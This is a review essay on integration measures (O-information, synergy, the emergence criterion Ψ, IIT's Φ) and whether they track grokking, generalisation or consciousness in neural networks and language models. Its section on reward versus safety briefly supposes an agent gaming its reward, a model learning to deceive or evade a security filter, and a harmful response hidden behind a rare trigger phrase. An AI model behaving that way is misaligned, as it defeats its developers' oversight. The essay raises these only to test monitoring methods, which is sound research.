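In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) applied O-information to a network trained on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after dividing by 97. They trained the two-layer network on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums, using five random starting points for each setting. Its hidden layer had 250 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

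Calculating Ω for every group of 250 units is impossible. They therefore sorted the units into ten clusters with similar activations and computed Ω for every combination of two or more clusters, which makes 1,013 combinations. The lowest Ω became the network's synergy score and the highest its redundancy score. With a weight decay of 0.1 (weight decay is a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights), they identified five phases:

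| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | – |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Loss has a smaller peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | – |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy rises |

The synergy score rose before test accuracy did, and was already falling by the time accuracy climbed. When Clauw and colleagues raised the weight decay to 2, the network had a single, larger peak in synergy and went straight to decoupling. They interpret the peak as the network combining features into a general solution, and the later fall as the removal of unneeded combinations.

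They also suggest that an early peak predicts whether a network will grok at all. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had the peak and grokked, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks that did not grok may never have fitted even the training data, which the ordinary training loss would have shown. In its usual implementation, their training algorithm (AdamW) shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At their learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight per step, and a weight decay of 50 overshoots zero and reverses the weight's sign.

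In another experiment, Clauw and colleagues trained the most synergistic groups of units with all other units set to zero. At the higher weight decay, the isolated group grokked in fewer passes through the data than the full network. However, the units outside the group did not do much worse, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

The lead itself is also uncertain. They set no threshold for a peak and tested only one architecture. They also reported no comparison with shuffled data, which matters when a score is the most extreme of about a thousand values. Both curves were rescaled from 0 to 1, so they do not show how large the synergy was. They say more models and statistical tests are necessary.

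### What later work says about grokking

Two years later, Riedl and Rosas still list the link between synergy and grokking as a conjecture. They expect synergy to appear late because, in a task like XOR, neither input predicts the answer by itself, so adjusting one weight at a time barely reduces the loss. Training should first find redundant patterns, which reduce the loss immediately, and reach the synergistic solution only when several weights happen to fit together.

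They propose testing the conjecture by tracking Ω in the hidden layer. They would count it as confirmed if Ω changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalising synergy delays the jump. A smooth drift in Ω alongside training accuracy would refute it. They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but that study fits the conjecture poorly because synergy fell and redundancy rose while test accuracy was improving. Readers also cannot tell from the rescaled curves whether Ω changed sign.

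A later study co-authored by Sebastiano Stramaglia found a jump towards redundancy. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained a tensor network, a classifier based on a method for describing chains of quantum particles, to sort small images of clothing into dresses, sneakers and bags. They computed Ω for the three output scores rather than for hidden units. Ω began strongly negative and jumped to positive at the same time as the transition they identify as grokking. In a second network, which overfitted satellite images of farmland, Ω rose but stayed negative.

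Although zero is a natural threshold for Ω, its sign cannot be a general mark of successful learning. For each image, the training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other two. If the three classes are equally common, these targets have an Ω of about −0.42 bits, so a network that matched them perfectly would be dominated by synergy. The clothing classifier was far from perfect, and its test accuracy on bags was sometimes below 10%. In this study too, the score accompanied the change, and nobody tested it on another architecture.

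The most serious challenge to the claimed lead comes from Sivasankar, who counted how many hidden units respond most strongly to the same mathematical pattern. This is a measure of agreement between units, not an integration score. In 180 training runs on modular multiplication and similar tasks, the agreement often appeared before grokking. But in all 179 runs that grokked, the network had also memorised its training data before grokking, and in every task memorisation had a longer average lead than the agreement did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data, including a peak in synergy, will come before grokking.

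Sivasankar fixed a threshold before the main runs, which made it possible to test whether runs with an earlier signal also grokked earlier. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18. An earlier version of the paper presented the measure as a cause and predictor of grokking, but Sivasankar withdrew both claims. Clauw and colleagues' synergy peak has not been tested this way, which would require many runs with the same settings but different grokking times.

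Other measures change after grokking. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network uses to represent its inputs. In simple networks trained on modular arithmetic, effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value and took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. With layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, 25% of the decline was complete at grokking, compared with 87% without it. This study did not compute synergy, but it shows how much the timing of an internal signal can depend on the architecture, and the risk of judging a network by one measurement taken as it starts to generalise.

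The network's internal change may not be sudden. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that hidden representations improve continuously throughout training, including before test accuracy starts to rise. If so, an integration score that changes gradually could be correct, and a sharp peak could be partly a product of the measure.

### The emergence criterion in agents and reservoirs

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas et al., 2020) introduced the emergence criterion Ψ, which is what a feature V of the whole system predicts about its own future minus what each part predicts about it. Researchers call a positive result "causal emergence", but in recordings of a system that nobody has intervened on, "causal" means only that one quantity helps to predict another.

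*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, May 2026) is the largest published test so far of whether such a score predicts the result of training. Pigozzi and Levin studied reinforcement learning agents in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. With two learning algorithms, two network types and ten random starting points for each combination, there were 240 runs.

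Their score is related to Ψ but not identical to it. It adds two kinds of information from ΦID: what only the whole predicts about the future of individual parts, and what only the whole predicts about its own future. To make the calculation manageable, they divided the 64 units of a hidden layer into two groups, averaged each group and decomposed the information in the two averages. This step discards much of what the 64 units do.

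They first tested whether the score just repeats familiar statistics such as entropy, autocorrelation (how closely a series resembles its own recent past) and effective dimension (how many directions the activity varies in). At most 6% of runs in any environment showed a significant correlation between the score and any of these. About 5% would do so by chance, so the score does not simply copy any one of them.

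Pigozzi and Levin then tested whether early values of the emergence score could predict an agent's final reward. They described the score's curve over the first 20% of training by features such as its slope and range, and gave these to a standard prediction algorithm. In all six environments, the predictions were better than those from any single familiar statistic. But predictions from all the familiar statistics together were better than those from the emergence score in four environments, equally good in one and worse in one. Adding the score to the full set improved predictions in three environments and made no difference in the other three.

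This is the best evidence that any of these scores can predict a later result, since the measurements came well before the outcome. But runs in the same environment used different algorithms and network types, which may differ in both their typical emergence curve and their typical reward. The predictor could then succeed by identifying the algorithm, without detecting how well a particular agent was learning. Training it on one network type and testing it on the other would help to rule this out, but Pigozzi and Levin mixed both types in their data. They also set no alarm threshold.

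Their results also suggest that the score would be a poor guide to moment-to-moment changes in performance. They measured whether the emergence curve moved in the direction associated with higher reward over a whole run, on a scale from −1 to 1. The values were positive in five environments, from 0.35 to 1.00, but −0.95 in Crafter. The same measure for changes from one step to the next was close to zero in every environment. A developer who saw the score drop could not conclude that the agent had just become worse, and in a new environment would not know whether a rise or a fall was good.

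Rajpal and Goodman (July 2026) used Ψ itself in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network contains a reservoir of 500 units with random connections that training never changes. The reservoir feeds a small trainable layer called a bottleneck, and a final layer uses the bottleneck's activity to predict the next value of a time series. The data came from systems of equations whose solutions trace complicated paths in three dimensions. The network trained on three such systems and then had to predict three others. It could predict the new systems only with the bottleneck; without it, the network fitted only the training data.

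Rajpal and Goodman defined V as the three main directions of variation in the bottleneck's activity and treated the 500 reservoir units as the parts. During training, Ψ fell and then rose to a maximum, while the prediction error fell steadily. They interpret the fall as memorisation and the rise as generalisation, and compare the turning point to grokking. Networks whose V predicted its own future well also tended to make smaller errors on both familiar and new systems. Rajpal and Goodman found a similar fall and rise in Ψ when they analysed recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

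The rise does not establish emergence, because they divided every value of Ψ by the absolute value of Ψ after the first epoch (one pass through the training data). If Ψ went from −200 to −100, the normalised score would rise from −1 to −0.5 while Ψ stayed negative. Rajpal and Goodman accept that Ψ can be negative in large systems and use it only for comparisons. Riedl and Rosas consider negative values inconclusive and suggest a version that corrects for subtracting redundant information more than once. Normalising also complicates the finding that harder tasks produce more emergence, since the first value may differ between tasks.

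The design is another reason for caution, because the reservoir's connections are fixed and training changes only V. The reservoir's units respond to the same data in the same way throughout training, so the rise in Ψ shows that the bottleneck found a better summary of the reservoir, not that the reservoir's units became more integrated.

Ψ started rising when the error was already falling, so it did not reveal an improvement that the error didn't show. In the rats, however, Ψ reached its lowest point before the error did. Rajpal and Goodman set no threshold, and they tested the network on new systems but did not test the score on new architectures. An earlier study, *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024), extends the link between emergence and good prediction to reservoirs with different connection patterns. In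 that study, strong emergence was nearly sufficient for success in every task and nearly necessary in most, and tuning a reservoir for either emergence or prediction increased the other.

### Why reward is not safety

Even a perfect forecast of reward would not be a forecast of safe behaviour, because reward only stands in for what the developer wants, and an agent can sometimes earn it in ways the developer did not intend. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for how little dirt its camera detects. It can earn full reward by cleaning the floor or by pushing the dirt under a rug, and a score that predicts reward would give the same favourable forecast in both cases.

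Pigozzi and Levin cannot separate these cases, because they record only reward. The grokking and reservoir studies have a similar limit, since correct sums and accurate predictions show only ability. Harmful skills can also generalise. If a model learns to deceive people it has never encountered, a score that follows generalisation should rise. A direct test would train two groups of agents to the same reward, one by doing the task and one by exploiting a loophole, and compare their scores.

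More modestly, a developer could use the score as an alarm for new abilities and repeat the safety tests whenever it changes suddenly. The score would not have to distinguish good behaviour from bad. But in all of these studies, the researchers already had a test for the ability. A developer of a large language model most needs warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and a single number for a layer does not identify them, because the same peak in synergy could appear whether the model was learning to add or to get around a security filter.

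## The view that integrated information belongs to physical causes, not activations

The scores discussed so far are computed from a network's activations. According to integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory of consciousness, Φ is a property of a physical object, such as a brain or a chip, and depends on what the object's parts can do to one another. Activations are numbers, and very different machines can produce the same numbers. If IIT is right, a score computed from activations does not measure Φ even roughly, and more data would not change that.

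### From interventions to system integrated information

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the latest version of the theory. They begin with properties they believe every experience has, such as being specific and being a unified whole, and turn each into a requirement for a physical system. The most basic requirement is cause-effect power, the ability of units to affect others and be affected in return.

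The calculation therefore starts from a transition probability matrix, a table of the probability of each next state given each current state. To fill it in, an experimenter would set all the units to a chosen state, let the system update once, record the result, and repeat for every possible state.

A recording of the system running by itself cannot replace these interventions. Suppose two switches copy each other at every step and both start at 0. They stay at 0 forever, so the recording has no entropy and any score based on mutual information is zero. But if an experimenter sets one switch to 1, the other turns on at the next step. Under IIT, this causal dependence counts toward integrated information, which is why inactive units can contribute to consciousness.

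Now make one of the connections unreliable. Unit A always copies B, but B copies A only 90% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value. With A's value written first, the matrix is:

| Current state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Intrinsic information measures how strongly the current state determines one particular next state:

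ii = p(next | current) × log₂ [ p(next | current) / p(next) ]

p(next) is the average probability of that next state when all current states are equally likely. The logarithm is the informativeness, which measures how far the current state raises the probability above that average. The factor in front is the selectivity, which reduces the result when other next states are also possible from the current state. IIT uses the next state with the highest value. From state 10 this is 01, which has a probability of 0.9 compared with an average of 0.25, so the intrinsic information is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or about 1.66. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an "ibit" because the probability weighting makes it different from an ordinary bit.

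System integrated information, written φs, is the part of this that disappears when one cuts the system. To cut a connection, one replaces its signal with random noise. The formula is the same, except that the probability after the cut replaces p(next):

| Connection cut | Probability of 01 after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B to A | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
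| Both | 0.25 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

The minimum information partition in IIT 4.0 is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss possible for that cut. Here that means the smallest loss per connection, so the partition cuts A's connection to B, which gives 0.76 ibits. IIT also requires the same calculation for the system's past, to measure how specifically the current state identifies a cause. φs is the smaller of the two results, which are equal in this example, so φs is 0.76 ibits.

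Many overlapping groups of units can have a positive φs, and IIT counts only the group with the highest value as a conscious entity. In an example with three units, Albantakis and colleagues find a φs of 0.17 for one pair, 0.13 for all three units and 0.06 for one unit of the pair alone. The pair is therefore the entity, and the third unit is part of its surroundings. The next step is to calculate Φ, which is supposed to give the amount of consciousness. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes and effects that subsets of the pair specify, and of the overlaps between them.

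The same competition determines whether the units are atoms, neurons or brain regions, and how long a time step lasts. In principle, this removes a weakness of the activation scores, where the analyst must choose the parts and the time step, but nobody can search through all the options for a real object.

### Why a simulation need not share the Φ of what it simulates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other and matched its function completely. They showed that, under IIT, systems with the same function can differ in their experience, whatever that function is. They conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's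 neurons, without reproducing the person's experience.

A brain and a computer simulating it differ in their physical connections. When one neuron influences another in a brain, a physical path runs between them. In the computer, both neurons are numbers in memory, and the same circuits fetch and update every number in turn. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that, under IIT, a computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure as a whole, whatever software it runs. Under the same theory, an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious in the same sense as a natural one if their causal structures were very similar.

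Suppose a developer runs the same language model on two machines, a conventional processor and a chip whose physical connections copy the network's. Apart from rounding errors, the activations match, so any score computed only from them also matches, even though the two machines could have very different values of φs.

Researchers could compute the scores by intervening on the activations instead of just recording them, as Mattsson and colleagues did for effective information. This would yield a true transition probability matrix, but the matrix would describe the calculation, not the machine that performs it. φs would also be zero for a network whose layers pass signals in only one direction, because φs requires each part to both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it.

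How much this matters depends on whether one accepts IIT. Computational functionalists believe that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, so they would consider the two machines equally conscious and the activations a reasonable place to look for consciousness. Findlay and colleagues' conclusion depends on IIT's principles, so it does not refute functionalism. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that how well each theory explains human consciousness will have to settle the disagreement, not how sophisticated AI systems become.

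The claim that a data centre's processors have low φs is also an extrapolation, though a plausible one. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed φs or Φ for any real physical system, or even a realistic model of one. The existing calculations are for small sets of binary units that update in discrete steps.

### Applying Φ to a language model's activations

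Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, computed Φ from activations anyway, using the formulas of both IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0. Li used theory-of-mind tests, in which people have to work out what someone else believes or means. The study fed the test questions and human volunteers' answers into four models (two Llama 3.1 models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) and tested whether answers with higher grades produced higher Φ.

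IIT's software needs a small system of binary units, whereas these models represent each token by 4,096 or 8,192 numbers. Li bridged the gap in five steps:

1. For each token of the answer, average the vectors of the question's tokens, giving more weight to those most similar to the answer token.
2. Join answers to the same question that received the same grade, adding AI-written paraphrases if there are too few. Search for a series of between 50 and about 1,000 tokens that comes closest to meeting IIT's assumptions.
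3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each vector to four numbers.
4. Replace each number with 1 if it is above its average over the series and 0 if it is below. Each token now corresponds to one of 16 states, such as 0110.
5. Count how often each state follows each other state, which gives a 16-by-16 transition matrix.

Li then calculated Φ for each state and averaged the results, weighted by how often each state occurred.

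The matrix has the format IIT requires, but its entries are the frequencies of transitions that happened to occur, not the results of interventions. The two silent switches would fill one row and leave the others empty. There are also few transitions from which to estimate the 256 entries, with 999 in a series of 1,000 tokens and only 49 in a series of 50. Li calculated Φ only for all four units together and so skipped the competition between overlapping groups, in which a smaller group might have scored higher.

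Li set three conditions for a possible sign of consciousness. Better answers had to have higher Φ for more than 80% of the questions in a task, the difference had to be statistically significant, and the IIT measures had to predict the grades better than a "span representation" did. The span representation, which has nothing to do with consciousness, consists of sixteen numbers: four for the first token of a passage, four for the last, and the products and differences of the two sets. Li trained a simple classifier on each measure and compared how well they separated the grades.

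In the main analysis, which varied the order of the joined answers, no case met all three conditions. Some layers met the first two, such as layer 24 of the smaller Llama model on a task about understanding hints. But the span representation usually predicted the grades better than any IIT measure, including those that, like it, had sixteen numbers. The comparison is fair because every measure used the same reduced data, and it suggests the grades were easier to read from the representations than from their integration.

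Two cases did meet all three conditions when Li shuffled the order of the numbers in each vector. Both came from the last layer of Mixtral on the Strange Stories task. Li calls this a tentative indication of consciousness, but it is weak evidence. If the same shuffle applies to every token, principal component analysis should find the same four components, apart from their signs, so the shuffle should change nothing. If the shuffle differs between tokens, it destroys the structure under study. Li also examined four models, thirteen layers, several tasks and two versions of Φ, so a few successes could easily arise by chance.

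Even a clear success would have been weak evidence about consciousness. The people who wrote the bad answers were as conscious as those who wrote the good ones, and IIT does not imply that consciousness rises with test scores. Li accepts that meeting the conditions would not show that the representations are conscious, and describes the four-unit network as hypothetical.

### A consciousness index as a measure of text generation

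Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of what Φ means by making no claim about consciousness. They adapted an index they had developed for studying consciousness and used it to compare different ways of generating text. The adapted index, Ψ′, is unrelated to the emergence criterion Ψ.

The index averages two standardised properties of activations over time, the Hurst exponent and metastability. The Hurst exponent describes how long fluctuations persist. It is about 0.5 when successive changes are unrelated and higher when a rise tends to follow a rise. Ugail and Howard scored values near 0.7 highest because they are typical of recordings from awake people. Metastability is how much the synchronisation between units varies. To calculate it, they extracted slow oscillations from the activations, measured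 how closely the units' oscillations were in step at each token, and took the standard deviation over the text.

They recorded 128 units of GPT-2-medium, an older and much smaller model than those in use today, while it wrote 256 tokens. Each of the five conditions had 15 trials:

| Condition | Average Ψ′ |
|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.411 |
| The same, with noise added to weights | 0.191 |
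| The same, with some attention heads removed | 0.167 |
| The same, with very random word choice | −0.194 |
| Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | −0.575 |

The order fits the idea that reasoning has richer dynamics, but of the four comparisons with the reasoning condition, only the one with random word choice remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ugail and Howard's statistics for repetition are also inconsistent, since they report a t-value of 2.48 but their averages and standard errors imply about 8.

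The experiments on damaged models have a more basic problem. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded activity in the earlier blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. The damage could therefore affect those activations only by changing the text the model generated, which it takes as input at the next step. Any difference in Ψ′ reflected a difference in the text, which an overseer could have read directly. When they used only the earliest layers, the model with missing heads scored higher than the intact one, at 0.444 versus 0.196. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effects on damaged models are indirect and recommend controlling for the randomness of the text.

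### Whether Φ has a single value

IIT's supporters can say that neither study measured Φ, but Φ has problems too. Barrett and Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ is undefined for most real systems, and Barrett and colleagues have now restated the objection. Calculating Φ requires the probability of the next state given only the current state. This probability is not available from many descriptions of a system, because the next state also depends on earlier states.

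Suppose a device cycles through three internal states and a lamp is on during only one of them, so the lamp goes on, off, off, on, off, off. When the lamp is off, it will turn on next if it was also off one step earlier, and stay off if it was on. The probability that it turns on next, given that it is off now, is therefore undefined until someone assumes how likely each history is. IIT requires comparing all possible descriptions of a system, so one description like this leaves the calculation incomplete. Barrett and colleagues considered treating all past histories as equally likely, but for some systems the result never converges as one includes more of the past.

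Language models have a similar problem. Attention heads read all the earlier tokens, so two moments with the same four-bit state in Li's analysis can have different continuations. Li tested each series for this kind of memory and discarded those that clearly had it, but a short series can pass because it contains too little data to reveal it.

IIT also assigns equal probability to every state, which is impossible for a continuous quantity with no fixed limits, such as a voltage. Activations stored in a computer can take only finitely many values, so this objection does not strictly apply to them. But the equal probabilities would cover many values that a trained network never produces.

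Other critics focus on ties. Moon (2019) argued that the theory can leave the quality of an experience undetermined when several candidates score equally, and Hanson and Walker showed that ties can allow more than one value of Φ for the same system. Albantakis and colleagues reply with rules based on the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". If several cuts tie for the minimum information partition, they choose the cut with the largest total loss. If overlapping groups of units tie for the highest φs, they choose the next best group that is not tied.

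These rules produce a single answer, but it can be unstable. In the two-unit example, suppose B also becomes a perfect copier. Cutting either connection now loses 1 ibit and cutting both loses 2, so all three cuts lose 1 ibit per connection. The rule breaks the tie by selecting the largest total, so φs is 2. If B instead copies A 99% of the time, there is no tie and φs is 0.98. A change of one percentage point in one connection has cut φs by about half. Exact ties may be rare in physical objects, where no two connections are identical, but they are common in the simplified models for which people can calculate φs.

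The rules also do not address systems with memory. Albantakis and colleagues assume discrete steps, a finite set of states and a complete description of the system, and they call the theory work in progress. Barrett and colleagues do not know whether a revision can fix the theory. They recommend calling existing measurements proxies for Φ, not approximations. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the possible error, and neither exists for Φ in a brain.

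They also distinguish strong IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities, from weak IIT, which looks for measures that accompany consciousness in particular experiments. Weak IIT allows scores based on recordings if someone can check them against known cases, but no such cases exist for language models.

### What an overseer could use

An overseer who is concerned about consciousness and accepts strong IIT should examine the hardware. Moving a model from ordinary processors to chips with brain-like connections could matter a great deal, even if its answers stayed the same. Activation scores would be irrelevant to the decision to move it. Integrated information cannot yet be calculated for either machine, so in practice the theory only provides a reason to be cautious about certain kinds of chip.

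Even a reliable Φ would leave difficult questions. Under IIT, a large enough grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ. Barrett and colleagues argue that such a grid would have only a minimal experience, comparable to an empty, unchanging space, and therefore recommend looking at several quantities instead of Φ alone. They also doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering, which would be the main question for someone worried about how AI systems are treated.

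The φs of the hardware is of little use to an overseer concerned with behaviour. If two machines can behave identically with different values of φs, the overseer doesn't need that value to predict what either will do. Activation scores at least depend on the model, and they could be useful without measuring consciousness. So far, though, these studies provide poor evidence that they are useful. A simpler summary of the same activations usually did better in Li's tests, and Ugail and Howard's clearest result was the detection of very random text.

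IIT's requirement to intervene on a system could be more useful to this overseer than its formula. A model may contain a harmful response that only a rare phrase triggers. Recordings of ordinary conversations would miss it, just as a recording of the two silent switches misses their connection. Setting activations directly might expose the response, but it could also cause false alarms, because many of the states an experimenter can impose would never occur in use. Li only recorded activations. Ugail and Howard intervened by removing attention heads and adding noise to weights, but they did not set the units they recorded to chosen states.

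## The case that there is no single quantity to monitor

Sceptics argue that researchers use "integration" as a name for several quantities, which rise and fall for different reasons. They therefore doubt that a system has a single amount of integration to measure. People who compute integration scores from activations and people who think integration belongs to hardware both accept that it does. If the sceptics are right, a developer who hears that a model's integration has increased learns little without knowing which formula produced the number. Much of the evidence for the sceptics' view comes from researchers who design such measures and want better ones.

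### Six formulas for integrated information

Mediano and colleagues compared six measures that need only recordings of a system, with no interventions. Let X be the state of the system now and X′ its state at the next time step. An analyst cuts the system into two parts, A and B, whose next states are A′ and B′. If the system's statistics stay the same over time, the measures are:

- Whole-minus-sum Φ = I(X; X′) − I(A; A′) − I(B; B′). This is what the whole predicts about its own next state, minus what each part predicts about its own.
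- Integrated stochastic interaction = H(A′ | A) + H(B′ | B) − H(X′ | X). This is the extra uncertainty about the next state when one predicts each part only from itself.
- Integrated synergy = I(X; X′) − max{ I(A; X′), I(B; X′) }, if one uses the MMI convention. This is the information about the next state that only the two parts together provide.
- Decoder-based Φ = I(X; X′) − I*. Here I* is the information someone could still extract while wrongly assuming that the parts do not affect each other.
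- Geometric Φ = the smallest D(p ‖ q), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p is the real system and q is any model in which each part's next state depends only on that part. This is the distance from the system to the nearest one without connections between the parts.
- Causal density = ½ [ I(A; B′ | B) + I(B; A′ | A) ]. This is how much each part helps to predict the other, beyond what the other predicts about itself. With more parts, it is an average over all ordered pairs.

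Decoder-based Φ needs one more formula. The mistaken assumption gives the probabilities q(x′ | x) = p(a′ | a) p(b′ | b), and I* is the largest value, over all settings of an exponent β, of

−Σ p(x′) log Σ p(x) q(x′ | x)^β + Σ p(x, x′) log q(x′ | x)^β

The exponent sharpens or flattens the mistaken probabilities to get as much information out of them as possible.

All six formulas sound like ways to measure the same thing. Two units that each hold 0 or 1 are enough to separate them:

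| System | Whole-minus-sum | Stochastic interaction | Synergy (MMI) | Decoder-based | Geometric | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units keep their shared bit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent units keep their own bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units copy a new coin flip at every step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit copies the other | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
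| New random values, but a match stays a match and a difference stays a difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*All values in bits.*

In the first row, whole-minus-sum Φ is −1 because it subtracts the shared bit twice. Adding the mutual information between A and B at a single moment, which is 1 bit here, turns the measure into stochastic interaction and removes the negative value. But the corrected measure also gives 1 bit to two units that receive the same coin flip and never affect each other.

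Integrated synergy has the opposite fault, at least under MMI, because it assigns 1 bit to two units with nothing in common. In the last row, geometric Φ and causal density are zero because neither unit's next value, taken alone, is predictable. Yet that system is the standard example of persistent synergy, the quantity used to claim that language models have a synergistic core. The system in which each unit copies the other is the only one where all six measures indicate integration.

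### What makes each score rise or fall

Mediano and colleagues ran a wider comparison on simulated networks, most of them with eight units. Each unit's next value was a weighted sum of the units' current values plus Gaussian noise. They varied the strength, density and arrangement of the connections, and how correlated the noise was across units. Correlated noise acts like an outside source that drives several units at once. For every measure, they used the lowest score over all ways of splitting the network into equal halves, so any disagreement between measures came from their formulas and not from different rules for splitting the network.

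In a network of two units, stronger connections raised every measure except whole-minus-sum Φ, which did not move steadily in either direction. More correlated noise drove the measures much further apart:

| Measure | Two units | Eight units, wired for high Φ | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Falls below zero | Stays positive | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | Rises |
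| Integrated synergy | Falls to zero | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Decoder-based Φ | Falls to zero | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Geometric Φ | No change | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Falls slightly | Falls |

The measures disagree with each other, and some also respond to the same change in opposite directions in different networks. Decoder-based Φ fell with correlated noise in the small network and rose in the random ones. A developer who learned what a falling score meant in one model could therefore misinterpret one in another.

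The measures disagreed less when the arrangement of the connections varied. Mediano and colleagues scored six networks with different wiring but the same overall strength, using uncorrelated noise. Every measure ranked the fully connected network last. Four ranked a one-way ring first, while stochastic interaction and causal density ranked it second. But the ranking depended on connection strength. With weaker connections, whole-minus-sum Φ was no longer highest for the ring but for two networks that an earlier study had optimised for it. It is also odd for a measure of complexity to rank a plain ring first, and none of the measures closely followed the complexity of the wiring.

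Mediano and colleagues called whole-minus-sum Φ erratic, but they did not conclude that integration is meaningless. They judged that integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density behaved sensibly enough to deserve further work. These three measures were highest when the units were partly independent and partly coordinated, as the theory requires.

Small linear networks differ greatly from transformers, so these results can't be used to estimate how much the measures would disagree in a language model. But the measures disagree most when parts of a network share a common input, and this is widespread in transformers. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and respond to the same text. Much of what two heads have in common could come from this shared input, which some of the formulas count as integration and others ignore.

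### A comparison that found agreement

Two years earlier, Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, had reported a more encouraging result. They simulated random networks of 12 units and computed causal density, decoder-based Φ and a version of whole-minus-sum Φ based on linear regression. They applied the two kinds of Φ across several ways of cutting the network, which gave seven scores in all. Across 15 networks, only 4 of the 21 correlations between those scores were statistically significant. They then simulated 100 more networks, using only the five scores that were quick to calculate. All ten correlations were significant, and Toker and Sommer described them as strong.

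Only some of the scores were closely correlated. The two kinds of Φ had a correlation of 0.96 when both treated every unit as a separate part, and 0.88 when both used a cut based on clusters of units. Causal density had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.54 with the other scores. At 0.24, one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, though with 100 networks even a weak relationship can be statistically significant.

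Differences in design explain most of the difference between the studies' results. Toker and Sommer gave every network 50 connections and the same overall strength, and did not vary the correlation of the noise. Their networks differed only in which units were connected and how strongly, and Mediano and colleagues also found the most agreement across differences of this kind. Toker and Sommer also left out stochastic interaction, geometric Φ and integrated synergy. The results are therefore compatible, because related formulas rank similar networks in a similar order but diverge when other conditions change. Training a model changes its connection strengths, its wiring and the influence of shared inputs at the same time, so a developer who follows a score through training is closer to the conditions of Mediano and colleagues' 2018 study.

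Toker and Sommer also ran a test with a known right answer, which is rare in this literature. They cut each network into two disconnected halves, in all 462 possible ways, and checked whether each score was reliably lower afterwards. Causal density detected the most cuts on average. The other scores detected nearly all cuts in networks that had initially scored high, but missed many in those that had scored low. Missing such a split would be a serious failure in a monitor. It would also be hard to spot, because the scores were least reliable in networks that had little integration before the cut.

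### Four choices behind every measure

The list of six is far from complete. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, set out a general recipe: replace the system with a version whose parts do not affect each other, and measure how badly that version predicts the real one. Anyone who follows it has to make four choices:

- how to build the disconnected version (five options), for example by feeding each part random noise in place of the other part's signals, or by finding the best fit;
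- which predictions to compare (four options), such as the next state of the whole system or of one part;
- what to treat as known about the current state (three options);
- how to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities (seven options).

Multiplying the options gives 420 measures. Tegmark found that most are always zero, undefined or duplicates of another measure. Others have serious flaws. One way of building the disconnected version always gives zero for a deterministic system, which would rule it out for a neural network that runs without random sampling. These exclusions left Tegmark with seven attractive candidates.

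This partly answers the sceptics, because it shows that reasonable requirements can eliminate nearly all the alternatives. But the remaining measures still differ in what they count as integration. For example, the light-sensitive cells of the eye affect the rest of the brain but receive little from it. A measure that compares predictions for the whole system is positive here, because ignoring the eye makes the brain harder to predict, while one that compares predictions for the eye alone is zero. Within a single pass through a language model, early layers affect later ones but not the reverse, so the choice of measure determines whether a pair of layers has any integration.

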